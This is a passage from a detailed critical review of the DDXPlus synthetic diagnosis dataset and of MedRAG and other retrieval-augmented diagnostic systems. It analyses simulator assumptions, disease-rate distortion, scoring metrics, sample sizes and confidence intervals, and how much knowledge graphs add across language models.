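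odds after = 1/48 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/48 ≈ 21.3

That is a probability of about 96%. Now suppose the ten findings are really five pairs, and the second finding in each pair only repeats the first. Only five ratios count:

odds after = 1/48 × 2⁵ = 32/48 ≈ 0.67

The probability is now 40%, so the disease is more likely absent than present. Most real pairs would fall between duplicates, which have a ratio of 2, and independent findings, which have a ratio of 4. If each pair has a ratio of 3, the probability is about 84%.

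When a system multiplies all ten ratios and gets a probability of 96%, that figure is correct for a DDXPlus patient but would be much too high for a real patient with the same findings. The ranking of diseases may be less distorted than the percentages, because double counting can inflate the rival diseases too, but a doctor who reads "96%" may well stop considering other diagnoses.

Independence also makes the simulated patients too typical. If five findings each occur in 60% of people with a disease and are independent, about 1% of patients (0.4⁵) have none of them. If the five always occurred together, 40% would have none. Real diseases fall between these extremes, so DDXPlus probably underrepresents patients with few of the expected findings, who are the ones a doctor is likely to miss.

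Fansi Tchango and colleagues report a result in the companion paper that fits this account. They tested BED, a method that needs no training, chooses questions by how informative they should be, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. It named the right disease for 99.5% of the test patients after an average of 5.5 questions, with less than a fifth of their findings uncovered. To become that certain from odds of 1 to 48, a doctor would need the opening complaint and each answer to multiply the odds by roughly four. Few real consultations yield such strong evidence, particularly without an examination or a test.

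### Rare diseases that are no longer rare

A simulator that used real disease rates would produce mostly colds, and a researcher would need an enormous number of patients to see a few cases of a rare disease. The DDXPlus team avoided this by forcing the rates into a range from 10% to 100%. Any rate below 10% became 10%, and any rate above 100% became 100%. (A yearly rate can exceed 100% when people catch the same illness more than once a year.)

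The program is therefore at most about ten times as likely to draw the most common disease as the rarest. The 49 diseases include acute sinusitis, which most family doctors see all the time, and myasthenia gravis, a rare disorder that weakens the muscles. In an ordinary clinic, acute sinusitis is far more than ten times as common as myasthenia gravis.

This is a sensible way to build a training set, but it changes what a positive answer means. The table shows the results for a hypothetical program with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity used on a million people, first with the disease at the average rate for 49 diseases and then at a rate more typical of a rare disease.

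| | Disease in 1 person in 49 | Disease in 1 person in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 20,408 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 18,367 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 48,980 | 49,995 |
| **Share of flags that are right** | **27%** | **0.2%** |

The program is equally good in both columns, but about one flag in four is right at the DDXPlus rate, compared with about one in 550 at the realistic rate. At the realistic rate, nearly 50,000 people without the disease face needless worry and tests. Newman-Toker and colleagues' warning about false alarms applies here, because a system that readily suggests rare diseases will do well on DDXPlus but could harm patients in a clinic.

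Some researchers make the disease rates even more equal when they choose their test cases. For example, in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) picked 50 patients by first taking one at random for each disease, so myasthenia gravis counts for as much as sinusitis.

A reader can undo some of this by reweighting a system's results to match real disease rates, if the paper reports how often the system confuses each disease with each of the others. Alam and colleagues published a table of these confusions, but most papers give only an average. Reweighting can't restore the 391 diseases that the DDXPlus team left out or the patients it discarded.

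### The patients and findings that are missing

The team discarded patients whose disease the rule-based system missed, because a reference differential without the true disease would be an odd training target. But a doctor would probably misdiagnose some of these patients too, so a dataset for studying misdiagnosis would ideally keep them.

Suppose the program makes 100 patients with a pneumothorax, and ten have findings so unusual that the rule-based system leaves pneumothorax off its list. The team removes those ten. A new system that would have missed only those ten now scores 90 out of 90 instead of 90 out of 100. The released records don't include the discarded patients, so nobody can tell from them how much the removal raises scores in practice.

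The records also lack many negative findings. A doctor who suspects a pneumothorax wants to know whether the patient has a fever, because a fever would suggest pneumonia. DDXPlus doesn't guarantee that a record includes such relevant negatives. Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, who converted the dataset into material for simulated conversations in *MTDiag* (2026), point out that a missing finding means only that the program didn't generate it, not that the patient denied having it.

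Chouayfati and colleagues treat every finding missing from a patient's list as a "no". This gives a system answers to all 223 questions, including many that no doctor would have thought to ask. If researchers instead give a language model only the findings on the list, the model can't tell a "no" from a question that nobody asked.

In a related experiment, Yang and Wu gave three language models some or all of a patient's recorded findings, without indicating how much of the record was included. A model could give a diagnosis, request one more finding or pass the case to a doctor. Even with the full record, Qwen 3.8 27B requested more in half of the 50 cases. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%, so much of this is probably due to Qwen being unusually cautious. Still, requesting more is reasonable when the record may lack negative findings a doctor would want.

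The patients' first complaints are also artificial. Each record marks one finding as the first complaint, which the program picks at random from the yes-or-no findings. A man with a collapsed lung might begin with some minor symptom and mention his stabbing chest pain only if asked. Chouayfati and colleagues kept these random openings for consistency, but they value the dataset more for its differentials and structured findings than for realistic openings. They added real emergency records and published case reports to cover what DDXPlus lacks.

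### What the scores measure

Researchers usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of patients for whom the system's first diagnosis is the disease that the program drew in step 2. A looser version counts the answer as correct if that disease appears anywhere on the system's list. Almost every trained system scores close to 100% on this version.

Other scores compare the system's list with the reference differential from the rule-based system. Precision is the share of the diseases on the system's list that are also on the reference list. Recall is the share of the reference list that the system includes. The F1 score combines them:

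F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference list has six diseases and a system names only the true one, its precision is 100% and its recall is 17%, so its F1 is 29%. The order of the list does not affect this score.

For systems that ask their own questions, researchers also measure how many questions the system asks and what share of the patient's findings it uncovers. Fansi Tchango and colleagues compared several such systems on the same test patients, who each start by giving one complaint. Two of them, AARLC and the team's own CASANDE, use reinforcement learning to learn which question to ask next. The team trained one version of each to name the true disease and another to reproduce the reference differential.

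| System | Trained to give | Questions asked | Top-1 accuracy | F1 against the reference list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARLC | True disease | 6.7 | 99.2% | 31.3% |
| AARLC | Reference list | 25.8 | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| CASANDE | True disease | 19.5 | 98.8% | 30.8% |
| CASANDE | Reference list | 19.7 | 69.7% | 94.2% |
| BED | No training | 5.5 | 99.5% | 31.0% |

A small trained model had already reached 99.2% top-1 accuracy in 2022, with fewer than seven questions. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), logistic regression, a simpler and standard statistical technique that adds up a weight for each finding, reached 99.5% on single-disease cases when given all of a patient's findings.

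The highest figure in the literature needs a correction. Alam and colleagues report 99.98% accuracy for DDxT, a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that reads the full record. But they also report an average recall of 99.44%, which means that the model found the right disease for about 99.4% of patients with each disease, on average. The higher figure probably comes from treating every patient as 49 yes-or-no decisions. If a model gives the wrong disease to 0.5% of patients, it makes two wrong decisions for each of them, one for the disease it missed and one for the disease it named:

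1 − (2 × 0.005)/49 ≈ 99.98%

DDxT's top-1 accuracy is therefore probably about 99.5%, close to that of logistic regression and BED. Several different methods seem unable to do much better than this, perhaps because the remaining patients have findings that fit two diseases equally well. Alam and colleagues did find that acute and chronic sinusitis were among the hardest diseases to diagnose correctly.

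Their comparison with earlier systems lists AARLC with a top-1 accuracy of 99.2% and an F1 of 78%. As the table above shows, those figures come from two separately trained versions, and neither achieved both.

Language models usually do worse than these small models, which were trained on about a million patients from the same simulator. Language models' scores also vary a lot with the test set-up. GPT-4o reached 91.6% diagnostic accuracy in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), but only 80.4% in *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), even though *H-DDx* allowed five guesses per patient. *H-DDx* gave the model the patient's complaint and history at once, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each free-text answer matched the true disease. A DDXPlus score from one paper therefore can't serve as the baseline for another unless the cases, prompts and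 grading match.

### The collapsed lung at the bottom of the list

One example patient in the dataset has a spontaneous pneumothorax, yet the reference differential ranks pneumothorax last. That ranking may still be reasonable, because chest pain and breathlessness can also come from the heart, and a doctor who has only talked to the patient might put a heart problem first. An examination and a chest X-ray would then usually reveal the pneumothorax.

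The dataset's scores give odd results for this patient. A system that copies the reference list exactly gets a perfect F1 but is marked wrong on top-1 accuracy, while one that answers only "pneumothorax" is marked right on top-1 accuracy but gets a poor F1. Neither score depends on whether anyone would have ordered the X-ray.

When CASANDE was trained to reproduce the reference lists, it matched them closely, with an F1 of 94.2%, but the first disease it listed was the true one for only 69.7% of patients. The reference lists must therefore put some other disease first for roughly three patients in ten. For this reason, Fansi Tchango and colleagues advise against using top-1 accuracy to judge models trained on these lists.

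The DDXPlus paper also argues that symptoms and medical history are often not enough to identify a single disease, so a doctor's list of possible diseases after the first conversation should usually have several entries. This is a convincing account of real medicine, but it is hard to reconcile with the top-1 results on the paper's own dataset, where accuracy reaches 99.5% after five or six questions.

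The successful methods most likely exploit how the simulator makes patients. The simulator uses a fixed probability for each finding and draws most findings independently, so a few answers can nearly always identify the disease. The rule-based system was a commercial product for use with real people, which may be why its reference lists leave more uncertainty about the diagnosis. If so, that uncertainty is closer to what a doctor faces, and the 99% scores mainly show that a model has learned the simulator.

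### Dangerous diseases

DDXPlus also labels each of the 49 diseases by severity. This is useful because top-1 accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so mistaking a cold for sinusitis lowers the score as much as mistaking a heart attack for heartburn.

Fansi Tchango and colleagues used the labels to build a score for how well a system handles severe diseases. It combines two rates:

- The rule-in rate is the share of the severe diseases on the reference list that the system also lists.
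- The rule-out rate is the share of the other severe diseases that the system leaves off.

The score is the harmonic mean of the rule-in and rule-out rates, so it is low whenever either rate is low. A system with a rule-out rate of 100% and a rule-in rate of 6% would score 11%.

The versions of AARLC, CASANDE and BED with top-1 accuracy near 99% all scored about 11%. When AARLC and CASANDE learned from the reference lists instead, they scored 69% and 74%. The 99% systems nearly always name the disease that the patient has, so their low score does not mean that they miss nearly all dangerous diseases. They score low because they assign that disease such high confidence that they drop the other dangerous diseases on the reference list. For the man with the collapsed lung, such a system would answer "pneumothorax" and leave out a heart attack.

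That confidence does no harm in the simulator, but it could be dangerous in a hospital, where the findings are less reliable and a doctor may use the list of diagnoses to decide which tests to order. A system that stays cautious about heart attacks will sometimes be less accurate on DDXPlus but safer for patients.

The team gave CASANDE extra rewards for behaving like a doctor, including one for ruling out severe diseases as the conversation went on. These rewards made little difference to the severity score, which was 73.6% without them and 73.9% with all of them. Nearly all the improvement came from training on a list of diseases instead of a single answer.

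Each disease has one label, so mild pneumonia in a healthy adult gets the same label as pneumonia that is killing a frail patient. The labels also don't record how much harm a delay would cause. The score treats the reference list as correct, so it penalises a system for considering a dangerous disease that the rule-based system overlooked.

### Why researchers use it, and what they can learn

Anyone can download DDXPlus and, under its open licence, reuse it with credit to the source. Hospital records are much harder to work with. Chouayfati and colleagues had to process theirs on a secure computer that kept no copies, and they can release that part of their dataset only to approved researchers. A student can send a thousand DDXPlus patients to a commercial language model without exposing anybody's medical history.

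DDXPlus is large enough for researchers to study all 49 of its diseases in detail and train models from scratch. It also improved on earlier datasets. Fansi Tchango and colleagues considered five and found that none included differential diagnoses. Those datasets recorded findings only as yes or no, whereas DDXPlus can record where a pain is and how bad it is.

The best argument for simulated patients is that their true disease is certain. The diagnosis in a hospital record may be wrong, so a system that gives a different one could be right. DDXPlus avoids this problem because it generates each patient's findings from the disease. Researchers can also control which findings a system receives. Yang and Wu could present the same patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their findings because they knew the complete record. These properties make the dataset good for catching basic failures, such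 as a model that ignores a finding or never asks a useful question.

*DDXPlus* warns against deploying a model trained on its data without first evaluating the model rigorously. The companion paper adds that simulated patients can differ from real ones in important ways, so results may not carry over. Both warnings apply equally to a language model with a graph attached, even if the language model wasn't trained on DDXPlus.

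Comparing one system with and without a graph on the same patients avoids some of these problems, because both versions face the same simplified cases. But a graph built from DDXPlus records still contains much of the information used to generate the test patients. The simulator starts from a table of diseases and their findings, and a program that collects findings from thousands of its patients will largely rebuild that table. MedRAG's method of attaching findings to diseases does this when the records come from DDXPlus. The resulting graph is a much better guide to the test patients than any hospital's records could be to its next patient.

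## Accuracy experiments on DDXPlus and on chronic pain patients

MedRAG named the right disease more often than six other retrieval systems on both DDXPlus and a test set from a hospital. The hospital set is more informative, because a graph built from DDXPlus records has an unusual advantage on DDXPlus patients. But the hospital set is very small, and MedRAG's lead there over the best of the other systems comes to about six patients. Its lead on DDXPlus is too small to rule out chance.

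### How the tests worked

Zhao and colleagues took 30 patients for each of the 49 diseases from the DDXPlus test set, 1,470 in total, because the rarest disease had only 30. They drew another 240 patients per disease from the training set, and these 11,760 records form the database that the systems search for similar patients.

The 551 chronic pain patients came from Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore and had 33 different diagnoses between them. Nine-tenths of their records went into the searchable database. The remaining 55 or so formed the test set, an average of fewer than two patients per diagnosis.

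Zhao and colleagues report accuracy for the broad category (L1), the subcategory (L2) and the named disease (L3).

The six rival systems all retrieve text for a language model, but none uses a graph. They differ mainly in when they search:

- Naive RAG searches once and asks the model to reason step by step.
- SR-RAG also searches once and adds the results to the prompt.
- FL-RAG searches again each time the model has written a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words).
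- FS-RAG alternates between a step of reasoning and a search.
- FLARE and DRAGIN search when the model seems unsure of what to write next.

| System | L3, pain | L3, DDXPlus | L2, pain | L2, DDXPlus | L1, pain | L1, DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedRAG | **66.04%** | **68.01%** | **75.47%** | **83.46%** | **79.25%** | 88.65% |
| SR-RAG | 54.72% | 52.16% | 60.38% | 70.28% | 73.58% | 78.65% |
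| FL-RAG | 49.09% | 66.78% | 50.91% | 83.32% | 65.45% | **90.12%** |
| FLARE | 45.16% | 31.02% | 48.39% | 56.70% | 54.84% | 71.09% |
| FS-RAG | 45.10% | 51.40% | 49.02% | 68.20% | 64.71% | 78.18% |
| Naive RAG | 43.40% | 56.84% | 54.72% | 71.89% | 75.47% | 79.28% |
| DRAGIN | 40.42% | 50.24% | 59.57% | 70.83% | 78.72% | 80.51% |

MedRAG was more accurate at identifying the specific disease than SR-RAG by 11.32 percentage points on the chronic pain patients, and than FL-RAG by 1.23 points on DDXPlus. On DDXPlus, FL-RAG was more accurate than MedRAG at the broadest level of diagnosis, and they were almost tied at the subcategory level.

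These competing methods aren't especially strong. Zhao and colleagues note that most of them were designed for short factual questions, and the more elaborate ones often did worse than the simple ones. On DDXPlus, logistic regression and other small trained models identify the right disease for about 99% of patients. Those models were trained on far more than 11,760 records, but a simple statistical model trained on the same 11,760 would have been a stronger baseline than FLARE.

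### How many patients the percentages represent

Zhao and colleagues report only percentages, but the number of patients can be calculated from them. MedRAG's three pain scores correspond to 42, 40 and 35 correct answers out of 53, and SR-RAG's to 39, 32 and 29. MedRAG's 11-point lead on the third score is therefore a difference of six patients.

The same calculation shows that the percentages for some of the other systems don't fit a total of 53. The totals that do fit range from 31 to 55.

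| System | Right disease | Patients scored | Accuracy | Accuracy if 55 patients were tested and unscored ones count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedRAG | 35 | 53 | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| SR-RAG | 29 | 53 | 54.7% | 52.7% |
| FL-RAG | 27 | 55 | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| FLARE | 14 | 31 | 45.2% | 25.5% |
| FS-RAG | 23 | 51 | 45.1% | 41.8% |
| Naive RAG | 23 | 53 | 43.4% | 41.8% |
| DRAGIN | 19 | 47 | 40.4% | 34.5% |

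Zhao and colleagues don't explain why the totals differ. Perhaps some systems gave no usable answer for some patients, and those patients were left out of the score. If so, the published figures overstate the accuracy of FLARE and DRAGIN. MedRAG's lead over SR-RAG hardly changes, because both have a total of 53.

With so few patients, the results depend heavily on chance. Zhao and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but Wilson's standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 53% to 77% for MedRAG and 41% to 67% for SR-RAG. A simple calculation that treats the two as separate samples gives a range for the difference from 7 points in SR-RAG's favour to 30 points in MedRAG's.

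That calculation is somewhat too pessimistic. Both systems presumably saw the same patients, so the comparison should depend on the patients that only one system got right. If MedRAG was right on all 29 patients that SR-RAG got right and on six more, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. If only MedRAG was right on nine patients and only SR-RAG was right on three, the figure would be about 15%. The paper has no patient-by-patient comparison, so either is possible.

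MedRAG's six-patient lead also calls for caution because apparently minor differences in set-up can change the results by as much. Naive RAG and SR-RAG both search once and put the results in the prompt, yet SR-RAG named the right disease for six more pain patients than naive RAG did. On DDXPlus, naive RAG was instead ahead of SR-RAG by nearly five points.

On DDXPlus, MedRAG's lead of 1.23 points over FL-RAG is about 18 patients out of 1,470. The percentages don't fit 1,470 exactly, so the number of scored patients was probably a little different. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference is somewhere between 2 points in FL-RAG's favour and 5 in MedRAG's. Both systems were tested on the same patients, but allowing for that is unlikely to make the lead statistically significant. It would be significant only if one system was right and the other wrong for fewer than about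 85 patients. Since both systems miss about a third of the patients, they would have to miss almost exactly the same ones.

Larger tests could settle both questions. Testing about 290 pain patients per system would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 11 points, again treating the samples as separate. The same chance of detecting the DDXPlus difference would require about 23,000 patients per system. That would take many language model calls, but the dataset has more than enough patients.

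### What the graph contributed

The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that MedRAG does better with its graph than without it. In the main results, naive RAG is the closest match to MedRAG without a graph. Its pain scores are identical to those Zhao and colleagues list elsewhere for the same language model, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, without a graph. Adding the graph raised the number of correct disease diagnoses from 23 to 35 out of 53. The 95% interval for that gain is wide, from about 4 to 41 percentage points, but excludes zero. On DDXPlus, the gain over naive RAG was 11 points, with an interval of about 8 to 15.

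The three levels also give a rough idea of which mistakes the graph prevents. If a correct disease always counts as correct at the broader levels too, the 53 pain patients divide up like this:

| Outcome | Naive RAG | SR-RAG | MedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right disease | 23 | 29 | 35 |
| Right subcategory, wrong disease | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Right category, wrong subcategory | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong category | 13 | 14 | 11 |

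Among the chronic pain patients, naive RAG placed 11 in the wrong subcategory and MedRAG placed two. MedRAG made less difference to errors within the right subcategory, which fell from six patients to five, even though the graph is supposed to help the model choose between similar diseases, such as stenosis and sciatica, which would share a subcategory. The pattern is the same on DDXPlus, where both methods picked the wrong disease within the right subcategory for about 15% of patients.

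This suggests that much of MedRAG's gain comes from the vote that selects a subcategory, rather than from the contrasts between diseases within it. The contrasts may still have helped, because most patients newly placed in the right subcategory also got the right disease. Zhao and colleagues give no results for individual diseases, so readers can't tell whether MedRAG confuses stenosis and sciatica less often. They could answer this directly by publishing how often each system confuses each pair of diseases.

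Their ablations of the graph, also on the pain patients, are consistent with a small role for the contrasts:

| Part removed from the graph | L1 | L2 | L3 | Right disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.25% | 75.47% | 67.92% | 36 of 53 |
| "Diagnostic key difference" nodes | 77.36% | 71.70% | 64.15% | 34 of 53 |
| "Augmented feature" nodes | 66.04% | 60.38% | 49.06% | 26 of 53 |
| Subcategory and disease levels | 63.64% | 57.58% | 51.52% | 17 of 33 |

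Removing the key differences lowered the score by 3.77 points, or two patients. That is only one patient more than the unexplained gap between the full system's score here and its score in the main results. Removing the augmented features lowered the score by 18.86 points, or ten patients, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The last row seems to come from only 33 patients, so its drop of 16.40 points isn't directly comparable with the others.

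It is unclear what the first two ablations removed, because the description of the method uses both names for the features that a language model writes for each disease. Perhaps the key differences are explicit contrasts, such as the opposite effects of sitting, and the augmented features include everything else the model wrote. If so, ordinary descriptions of each disease help far more than the contrasts that give a diagnostic knowledge graph its name, but two patients are too few to be confident of this.

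Further experiments separated the effect of the graph from that of the patient records. The model received the most similar records, random records or none, combined with features of the matching subcategory, features of a random subcategory or none. Compared with random features or none, the matching features raised accuracy by an average of 18.88 points at L1, 26.92 at L2 and 18.89 at L3, and the gain was again largest for the subcategory. The content of the graph evidently matters, since a random subcategory adds a similar amount of text in the same format.

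Random records also worked better than no records, although a random patient's record has no obvious bearing on the diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research on this effect. One likely explanation is that any record from the hospital shows the model how doctors there word a diagnosis. The model may identify the right condition but use a name that the scoring doesn't accept. Similarly, when the records were random, a random subcategory gave better results at L1 and L2 than no graph. Some of the benefit of retrieval may therefore be that it shows the model the hospital's vocabulary, which raises the score without improving the diagnosis.

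### Lenient scoring and uncertain labels

The hospital's doctors sometimes recorded only a type of pain instead of a disease. For these patients, Zhao and colleagues counted any disease associated with that type of pain as a correct answer. If a doctor had written "low back pain", for example, lumbar spondylosis and lumbar canal stenosis might both have counted.

This is a reasonable way to handle a vague label, but it means the L3 score doesn't only measure naming the right disease. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of the labels were types of pain or who decided which diseases matched. If ten of the 53 patients had such labels and MedRAG got credit for all of them, its accuracy on the other 43 would be 58% instead of 66%.

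The rule could also favour one system over another, even if Zhao and colleagues applied it to all of them. A system that always names a specific disease gets credit when the label is vague and may be right when the label is specific, whereas a general answer such as "back pain" is wrong whenever the label is specific. MedRAG's prompt steers the model towards named diseases, so MedRAG may benefit from the rule. A separate score for patients with specific labels would show whether it does.

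Even a specific label may be wrong, and one of the team's own examples shows how difficult this is to judge. Their follow-up paper, *A Smart Multimodal Healthcare Copilot with Powerful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes a 47-year-old who has difficulty walking and pain that spreads from the right lower back through the buttock to the back of the leg. Three language models without the graph listed sciatica first or close to first, and one also listed spinal stenosis. MedRAG's diagnosis was "lumbar canal stenosis", which the team treats as correct.

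But pain along that path is the standard description of sciatica, and stenosis is less common at 47 than in old age. The published extract of the record omits some details that may well have pointed to stenosis. MedRAG's output also included a suggested question for the patient about whether the pain was worse when standing or walking downhill. The answer could help confirm the diagnosis already given. A doctor might reasonably prefer the longer list until the patient answered. Under top-1 accuracy, the longer list counts as correct only if stenosis comes first.

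### Whether the test patients were new to the system

A fair test requires that the system has never seen the test patients. Zhao and colleagues state that the database the system searches for similar records held only the training portion of the data. They build the graph from "an EHR database" (electronic health records) and use the same symbol for it as for the searched database, which suggests that the graph also excluded the test patients. But they never state this outright, and their follow-up paper mentions only "the existing EHR database".

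If the test patients had been included, it would matter a good deal, because their own features would already be in the graph as findings attached to the correct disease. A search for the closest match to "leg hurts after a few minutes of walking" would find those exact words, and the vote would go to the right subcategory almost automatically. This would produce a large gain at the subcategory level, where MedRAG's gain is largest. A vote that worked well without the test patients' data would have the same effect, so we can't tell from the scores which happened. Outsiders can't check the pain results because the records are private, but anyone could rebuild the DDXPlus graph from the training patients alone and repeat that test.

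No split of DDXPlus can make the test patients entirely new, because the similar records that a system retrieves and the findings in the graph come from the same simulator as the test patients.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DoctorRAG*, give an indication of how much this can help. Their system searches both a collection of medical exam questions and textbooks and a database of past patients. They compared it with a language model alone, with an ordinary search of the medical texts, and with Graph RAG, a general method that has a language model turn texts into a graph. On the English version of DDXPlus, the diagnostic accuracy was:

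| Language model | Alone | With text search | With Graph RAG | With DoctorRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 82.07% | 82.19% | 85.50% | 98.27% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 84.13% | 84.18% | 87.82% | 94.80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.60% | 87.83% | 88.93% | 96.87% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 89.60% | 89.78% | 92.37% | 97.67% |

Searching medical texts barely improved accuracy. DoctorRAG, which also searches the records of about a million other DDXPlus patients, added 8 to 16 points. On DialMed, a set of Chinese medical dialogues, the same system added only 1 to 6 points. The patient records may not explain the whole gain on DDXPlus, because DoctorRAG differs from the text search in other ways and Lu and colleagues didn't test it there without the records. When they removed the records on DialMed, accuracy fell by only 1.36 points.

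Lu and colleagues excluded each test patient's own record and any other record with a similarity above 0.99. This guards against near-copies, but the remaining records still come from the same simulator as the test patients. MedRAG had far fewer records to search, 240 per disease compared with an average of about 21,000. All the systems in its comparison searched the same kind of records, so the shared simulator can't by itself explain MedRAG's lead. It does make a score of 68% a poor guide to how the system would do with real hospital patients.

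### Other graphs tested on DDXPlus

No other research group seems to have published a rerun of MedRAG on either test set. The follow-up paper reports the same text-based scores as the original for the pain patients, and adds a version that takes speech from the consultation as input. With GPT-4o as the language model, accuracy for the named disease was 70.58% with voice input and 73.23% with text.

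The Graph RAG results are therefore useful as an independent test of the general idea. In English, the four models scored between 1 and 4 points higher with the graph than with ordinary text search. Lu and colleagues also tested the French version of DDXPlus, where the gains were mostly larger, from about 3 to 8 points. They give no confidence intervals. Graph RAG isn't designed to record the differences between similar diseases, so a diagnostic knowledge graph might do better. Still, a gain of a few points is much smaller than the 11 points that MedRAG's graph added to a small model on the same dataset.

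Baseline accuracy probably explains part of that difference. Naive RAG with an 8-billion-parameter model got 43% of the DDXPlus patients wrong. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, the language models without a graph scored between 80.7% and 94.6% on DDXPlus, all well above MedRAG's 68%. The two set-ups are too different to compare directly, but a graph has fewer errors to correct when the model is already right nine times in ten.

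Cheng and colleagues tested LogosKG on DDXPlus with GPT-4.1 and two small open models. In the first round, LogosKG filtered the model's guesses, which raised precision and lowered recall. In the second, it gave the model more diseases from the graph, raising recall above its original level while slightly reducing precision. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, generally improved, more so on DDXPlus than on hospital progress notes.

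The scores tended to rise as Cheng and colleagues extended the search, up to five links from the patient's findings. They conclude that distant connections are useful, but the scores may instead have risen because the filter removed fewer diagnoses. In PrimeKG, a typical hospital note had 215 possible diagnoses within two links and 42,533 within five. A filter that allows more than 40,000 diagnoses will seldom remove any, including correct ones. Cheng and colleagues don't give the equivalent counts for DDXPlus.

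They also used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to rate the answers with a rubric for clinical documents. With the five-link search in UMLS, GPT-4.1's average rating on DDXPlus rose from 3.56 to 3.82 out of 5 after both rounds, mostly because the answers were shorter and better organised. That is of little benefit to a patient if the answer no longer lists their disease. The rating for succinctness rose from 4.01 to 4.89, while thoroughness fell from 2.38 to 2.11 and usefulness from 3.54 to 3.42. Across the three models and two graphs, thoroughness improved in only one of the six combinations.

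When Cheng and colleagues first trained the two small models on labelled cases, the graph hardly improved the results and sometimes made them worse. They suggest that the trained models had learned how diseases appear in the data, and that the filter then removed correct answers because the graph lacked the relevant link. They recommend the method mainly where labelled cases are scarce, as with rare diseases, whereas DDXPlus has more than a million labelled patients.

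### What "reducing misdiagnosis rates" means

The MedRAG paper never defines or reports a misdiagnosis rate. The closest measure is the share of answers that Zhao and colleagues scored as incorrect, which is 100% minus the accuracy. That share was 34.0% for MedRAG and 45.3% for SR-RAG on the chronic pain patients, and 32.0% for MedRAG and 33.2% for FL-RAG on DDXPlus. The claim to have reduced misdiagnosis is based on comparing computer programs with each other, and the DDXPlus half of the comparison uses synthetic patients.

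In its conclusion, the paper claims a reduction in misdiagnosis particularly "for diseases with similar manifestations". The scores support this only weakly, because mistakes between diseases in the same subcategory were about as common with the graph as without it, although some similar diseases may be in different subcategories.

The hospital test scored MedRAG against the doctors' own diagnoses, so the doctors would have a misdiagnosis rate of zero and MedRAG could at best equal them. If a doctor had mistaken stenosis for sciatica, MedRAG's answer would have counted as correct only if it repeated the mistake.

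To find out whether MedRAG could prevent misdiagnosis, researchers would need a more reliable reference than the original diagnosis, such as the results of later scans or the agreed opinion of several specialists who had followed the patient's progress. They could then count how often MedRAG was right when the first doctor was wrong, and how often the reverse happened, but Zhao and colleagues report neither number.

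## Whether stronger models still gain, and how grounded answers go wrong

MedRAG outperformed the other retrieval systems when run with Llama-3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. With a stronger model, a graph has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that it could turn into wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues also ran MedRAG with six other models, and the graph's benefit varied greatly.

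### MedRAG with seven language models

All seven models diagnosed the chronic pain patients from the Singapore hospital, with and without the graph. They received records of similar patients both times, so the difference in results comes from the graph and the instructions for using it. The fifth column shows the net share of wrong disease names that the graph removed.

| Language model | L3 without graph | L3 with graph | Gain in points | Wrong answers removed | L1 without graph | L1 with graph |
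|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22.34% | 63.46% | 41.12 | 53% | 60.38% | 84.62% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 39.62% | 64.29% | 24.67 | 41% | 66.04% | 80.36% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 43.40% | 66.04% | 22.64 | 40% | 75.47% | 79.25% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 45.28% | 50.57% | 5.29 | 10% | 83.02% | 70.56% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 56.60% | 71.70% | 15.10 | 35% | 86.79% | 86.79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.60% | 60.38% | 3.78 | 9% | 88.68% | 85.85% |
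| GPT-4o | 60.38% | 73.23% | 12.85 | 32% | 90.57% | 91.87% |

Among the four open models, the gain shrinks as the starting accuracy rises. But a model that starts at 60% has less room to improve than one that starts at 22%. Measured by the share of errors removed, GPT-4o benefited nearly as much as Llama-3.1 70B, while GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini hardly benefited, so the gain depends on more than the strength of the model.

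With about 53 patients, each percentage point represents roughly half a patient. GPT-4o-mini's gain is two patients and GPT-4o's is about seven. If the two GPT-4o results are treated as separate samples, the true effect could be anywhere from 5 points worse to 31 points better. Mixtral's gain is far too large to be due to chance. Several of the OpenAI models' scores with the graph don't correspond to a whole number of patients, perhaps because they are averages of several runs.

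The graph also narrowed the differences between models. Llama-3.1 8B with the graph named the right disease for 35 patients, compared with 32 for GPT-4o without it. That could matter to a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers and keep its records on site.

### Why two models got worse at the broad category

In Zhao and colleagues' table, adding the graph lowered accuracy for the broad category (L1) by 12 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and by 3 for GPT-4o-mini, although they write that it improves accuracy at all three levels for every model. They suggest that these two models have too few parameters to handle fine distinctions between similar diseases, so those distinctions blur the boundaries between categories.

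Model size doesn't explain the pattern well. Llama-3.1 has only 8 billion parameters and Mixtral uses about 13 billion at a time, yet both improved at L1. Zhao and colleagues list no sizes for the OpenAI models. If fine detail were the problem, it would probably hurt performance on the named disease most, but both affected models improved there.

A more likely cause is the vote that picks a subcategory. The vote happens before the language model receives any input, so its result is the same whichever model writes the answer. Mixtral found the right subcategory for 32% of patients without the graph and 83% with it. Given such a large gain, the vote was probably right for at least three-quarters of patients.

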